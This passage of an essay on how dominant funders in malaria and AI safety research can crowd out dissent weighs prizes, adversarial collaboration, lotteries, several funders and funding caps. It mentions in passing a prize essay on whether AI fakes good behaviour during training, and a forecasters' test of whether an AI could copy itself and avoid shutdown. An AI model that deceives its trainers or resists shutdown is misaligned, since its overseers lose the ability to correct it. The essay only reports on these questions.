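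Malaria research has no obvious equivalent of the car makers, since nobody profits from rejecting a preventive drug. The Gates Foundation could still have paid for an independent review and let WHO choose the reviewers, the questions and the timing.

### Paying for disagreement

Funders can also offer prizes to people who show them to be wrong. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, held an AI Worldviews Contest with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote about how likely artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, was to arrive by 2043, or how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. A panel of the funder's own employees judged the 135 entries by how much they informed the panel's thinking.

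| Prize | Winners | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Low interest rates suggest that investors do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is very unlikely to fake good behaviour during training by default |
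| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparisons with past events give a starting estimate of the risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Allowing properly for uncertainty makes low-risk futures more likely |

Most of the winners thought the danger was smaller or further off than many people at Open Philanthropy did, and the funder deserves credit for paying them. But the judges said they did not endorse every argument, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have reported changing its estimates or grants as a result. AI has since advanced very quickly, so the judges may have been right not to change their views, and the lack of a reported change is not proof of a closed mind.

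The Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had set a clearer test in 2022 by publishing its own probabilities and offering up to $1.5 million for work that changed them by stated amounts. FTX collapsed before the contest closed, so nobody found out whether a funder would pay a critic that much.

Contests about narrower questions may work better, because a funder can correct one estimate without admitting that its whole strategy was mistaken. GiveWell, which recommends charities, ran one in 2022 on its cost-effectiveness estimates. It also awarded $20,000 for the earlier critique that had inspired the contest. That critique argued that GiveWell's model of treating children for worms ignored signs that the benefits fade over time, and GiveWell said it expected to lower its estimate.

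Prizes cost little. The whole Worldviews Contest cost less than 0.1 percent of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. But prizes do little to keep dissenters in a field, because a prize is a single payment for finished work and a sceptical researcher needs a salary.

### Designing a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. Supporters of two leading theories of consciousness did this with money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Laboratories tested 256 people, and results published in 2025 contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither side gave up its theory, but both now have to explain the specific predictions that failed.

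The method has worked less well for predictions about AI. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The two groups identified some events that would bring their views closer, such as testers finding before 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but most of their disagreement concerned things no short-term test could settle.

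IPTi would have been a much better subject, because trials could answer most of the questions about it. Before the trials began, the consortium and its critics could have agreed on how much protection would justify treating healthy infants, how long to look for rebound, and how many severe skin reactions would stop the policy. That would have made it harder for WHO to change its standards halfway through and for the consortium to choose favourable outcomes afterwards.

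This remedy requires credible opponents. If a funder's choices have already driven them out of a field, the funder may have to pay to bring some back.

### More large funders

The donor adviser who complained of Coefficient's dominance argues that two funders of its size would be better than one funder twice as big. If Coefficient drops a large grantee, often nobody else can take over most of the budget, so one grantmaker's mistake can close an organisation. The whole field can also miss what Coefficient overlooks.

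Relying on one funder is also dangerous even if nobody misjudges the research. The US government paid for 37 percent of the malaria response between 2010 and 2023. WHO reports that after the US cut funding in 2025, modellers estimated that losing the President's Malaria Initiative could lead to 107,000 more deaths in 27 African countries by the end of the year. In April 2025, WHO's malaria advisers called for countries to rely less on any single donor.

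The adviser cites Warren Buffett's giving as a warning. In 2006 Buffett promised most of his fortune to the Gates Foundation instead of setting up his own foundation, and many people praised him for putting results before ego. If he had set up one of similar size, malaria scientists might have had a second place to apply for funding. Buffett has since cut the Gates Foundation out of his will, and in 2026 he left it out of his mid-year gifts for the first time.

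A new funder costs more to run, and two organisations may investigate the same applicant or accidentally pay for the same work. Inexperienced grantmakers will also make worse choices at first. The adviser accepts these drawbacks, but he doubts that the existing funders could spend the expected AI fortunes quickly, because he thinks a large funder can at most double its grants each year.

A more serious objection is that new funders might hire the same people and share their opinions. The adviser replies that new foundations could recruit elsewhere, for example among the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. Having several funders also doesn't guarantee independent judgement. Coefficient has given about $1 billion, including $175 million for 2026, to GiveWell, which distributes the money and looks like an alternative to Coefficient in global health. As Holman and Bruner's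 model showed, a second funder also has to avoid judging applicants by success that came from the first funder's money.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described another danger, the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides. Suppose that each funder has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and a 60 percent chance of recognising a good one. If their judgements are independent, the results depend on how many funders have to agree:

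| Who has to say yes | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 10% | 60% |
| Any one of five funders | 41% | 99% |
| At least two of five | 8% | 91% |
| At least three of five | 1% | 68% |

The second row shows the curse. If each of five funders has a 10 percent chance of making the mistake, the chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the harmful project goes ahead 41 percent of the time. With fifteen large funders it would go ahead 79 percent of the time, though the adviser expects there to be fewer than fifteen.

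Requiring two funders to agree does better than a single funder on both counts. Funders could apply this rule only to projects that might do lasting harm. In malaria research, a bad grant usually just wastes money, so the field would gain more from letting any one funder approve a project. In AI safety, a project could make dangerous technology easier to build, so the unilateralist's curse is a stronger objection to that approach. But relying on a single funder isn't safe either, because its one decision-maker may be wrong.

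The table also shows why the funders' staff matter. If all five funders always made the same mistakes, every row would be the same as the first. Funders who confer to avoid the curse will gradually come to think alike, so they would do best to record their own judgements before talking.

### Changing how grants work

A dominant funder can also make its grantees less afraid of losing their funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds biologists for several years at a time and lets them change projects. If it does not renew their funding, it gives them time to find other money. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared its scientists with similarly accomplished ones who had ordinary NIH grants. The institute's scientists published nearly twice as many papers that ranked among the most cited 1 percent. They also had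 more failures, as one would expect if they took more risks.

The institute chose its scientists carefully, so their talent may explain part of the difference. The study also measured creativity, not willingness to contradict a funder. Still, if grantees become cautious only in the year before renewal, they are cautious for a fifth of a five-year grant and half of a two-year one. The drawback of longer grants is that the funder supports some poor work for longer.

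In a part-lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Suppose that 60 proposals are good enough, 40 from a camp the funder likes and 20 from its rivals, and there is money for 20 grants. A funder that ranked the proposals could easily give every grant to the camp it likes, while a lottery would give the rivals about seven on average.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used such a lottery since 2013 for grants meant for unconventional ideas. In a later survey of its applicants, 63 percent of respondents approved of using a lottery for these grants, but only 40 percent wanted one for other kinds. The survey shows that scientists can tolerate lotteries, but it doesn't show whether lotteries produce more varied science. A funder that uses a lottery gives up whatever ability it has to tell a good proposal from an excellent one.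 It can still exclude a rival camp by setting the minimum quality standard with its own methods in mind.

The simplest protection against dependence is a limit on how much of a grantee's budget one funder may supply. GiveWell has long had a policy of taking no more than 20 percent of its operating budget from any one donor. US tax law also discourages many charities from relying on one donor, because they normally have to show that at least a third of their support comes from the public, and large gifts from one donor count only partly toward that third.

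A strict limit would greatly reduce funding where other money is scarce. If no AI safety group could get more than half its budget from Coefficient, Coefficient could give no more in total than all the other funders combined. By Manifund's figures, that would have cut its 2025 grants from $409 million to $157 million. On the estimates for 2026, the cut would be much smaller, from $1 billion to about $850 million. A limit makes more sense once other funders give more, because imposing it earlier would mainly shrink the field.

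### Which remedy suits which problem?

Some remedies address selection (who gets paid and stays in the field), while others address correlation (experts making the same mistakes) or fear. No study has compared them directly, so these ratings are judgements based on how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Selection | Correlation | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several large funders with different staff | Strong | Strong | Strong |
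| Part-lotteries | Strong | Some | Some |
| Adversarial collaboration | Weak | Strong | Some |
| Separate expert committee | Weak | Some | Some |
| Outside review that both sides pay for | Weak | Some | Weak |
| Long unrestricted grants | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Limits on one funder's share of a budget | Weak | Weak | Strong, if other money exists |
| Prizes for critics | Weak | Some | Weak |

New funders are the best protection against dissenters being selected out of the field, because they can pay dissenters' salaries for a whole career. Partial lotteries for grants are less effective because they help only dissenters who have stayed in the field long enough to apply. Adversarial collaboration may do more than new funders to prevent correlated errors, because scientists with different funders can still have learned the same mistaken methods. Members of a committee drawn entirely from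 one small field can also share those methods, even if they carefully declare their interests.

Long grants are probably the best first step against fear, because the dominant funder can introduce them on its own. But they could make selection worse. If a funder has already filled a field with people who share its views, longer grants will keep those people in place, and they will have little to disagree about even though they feel free to speak.
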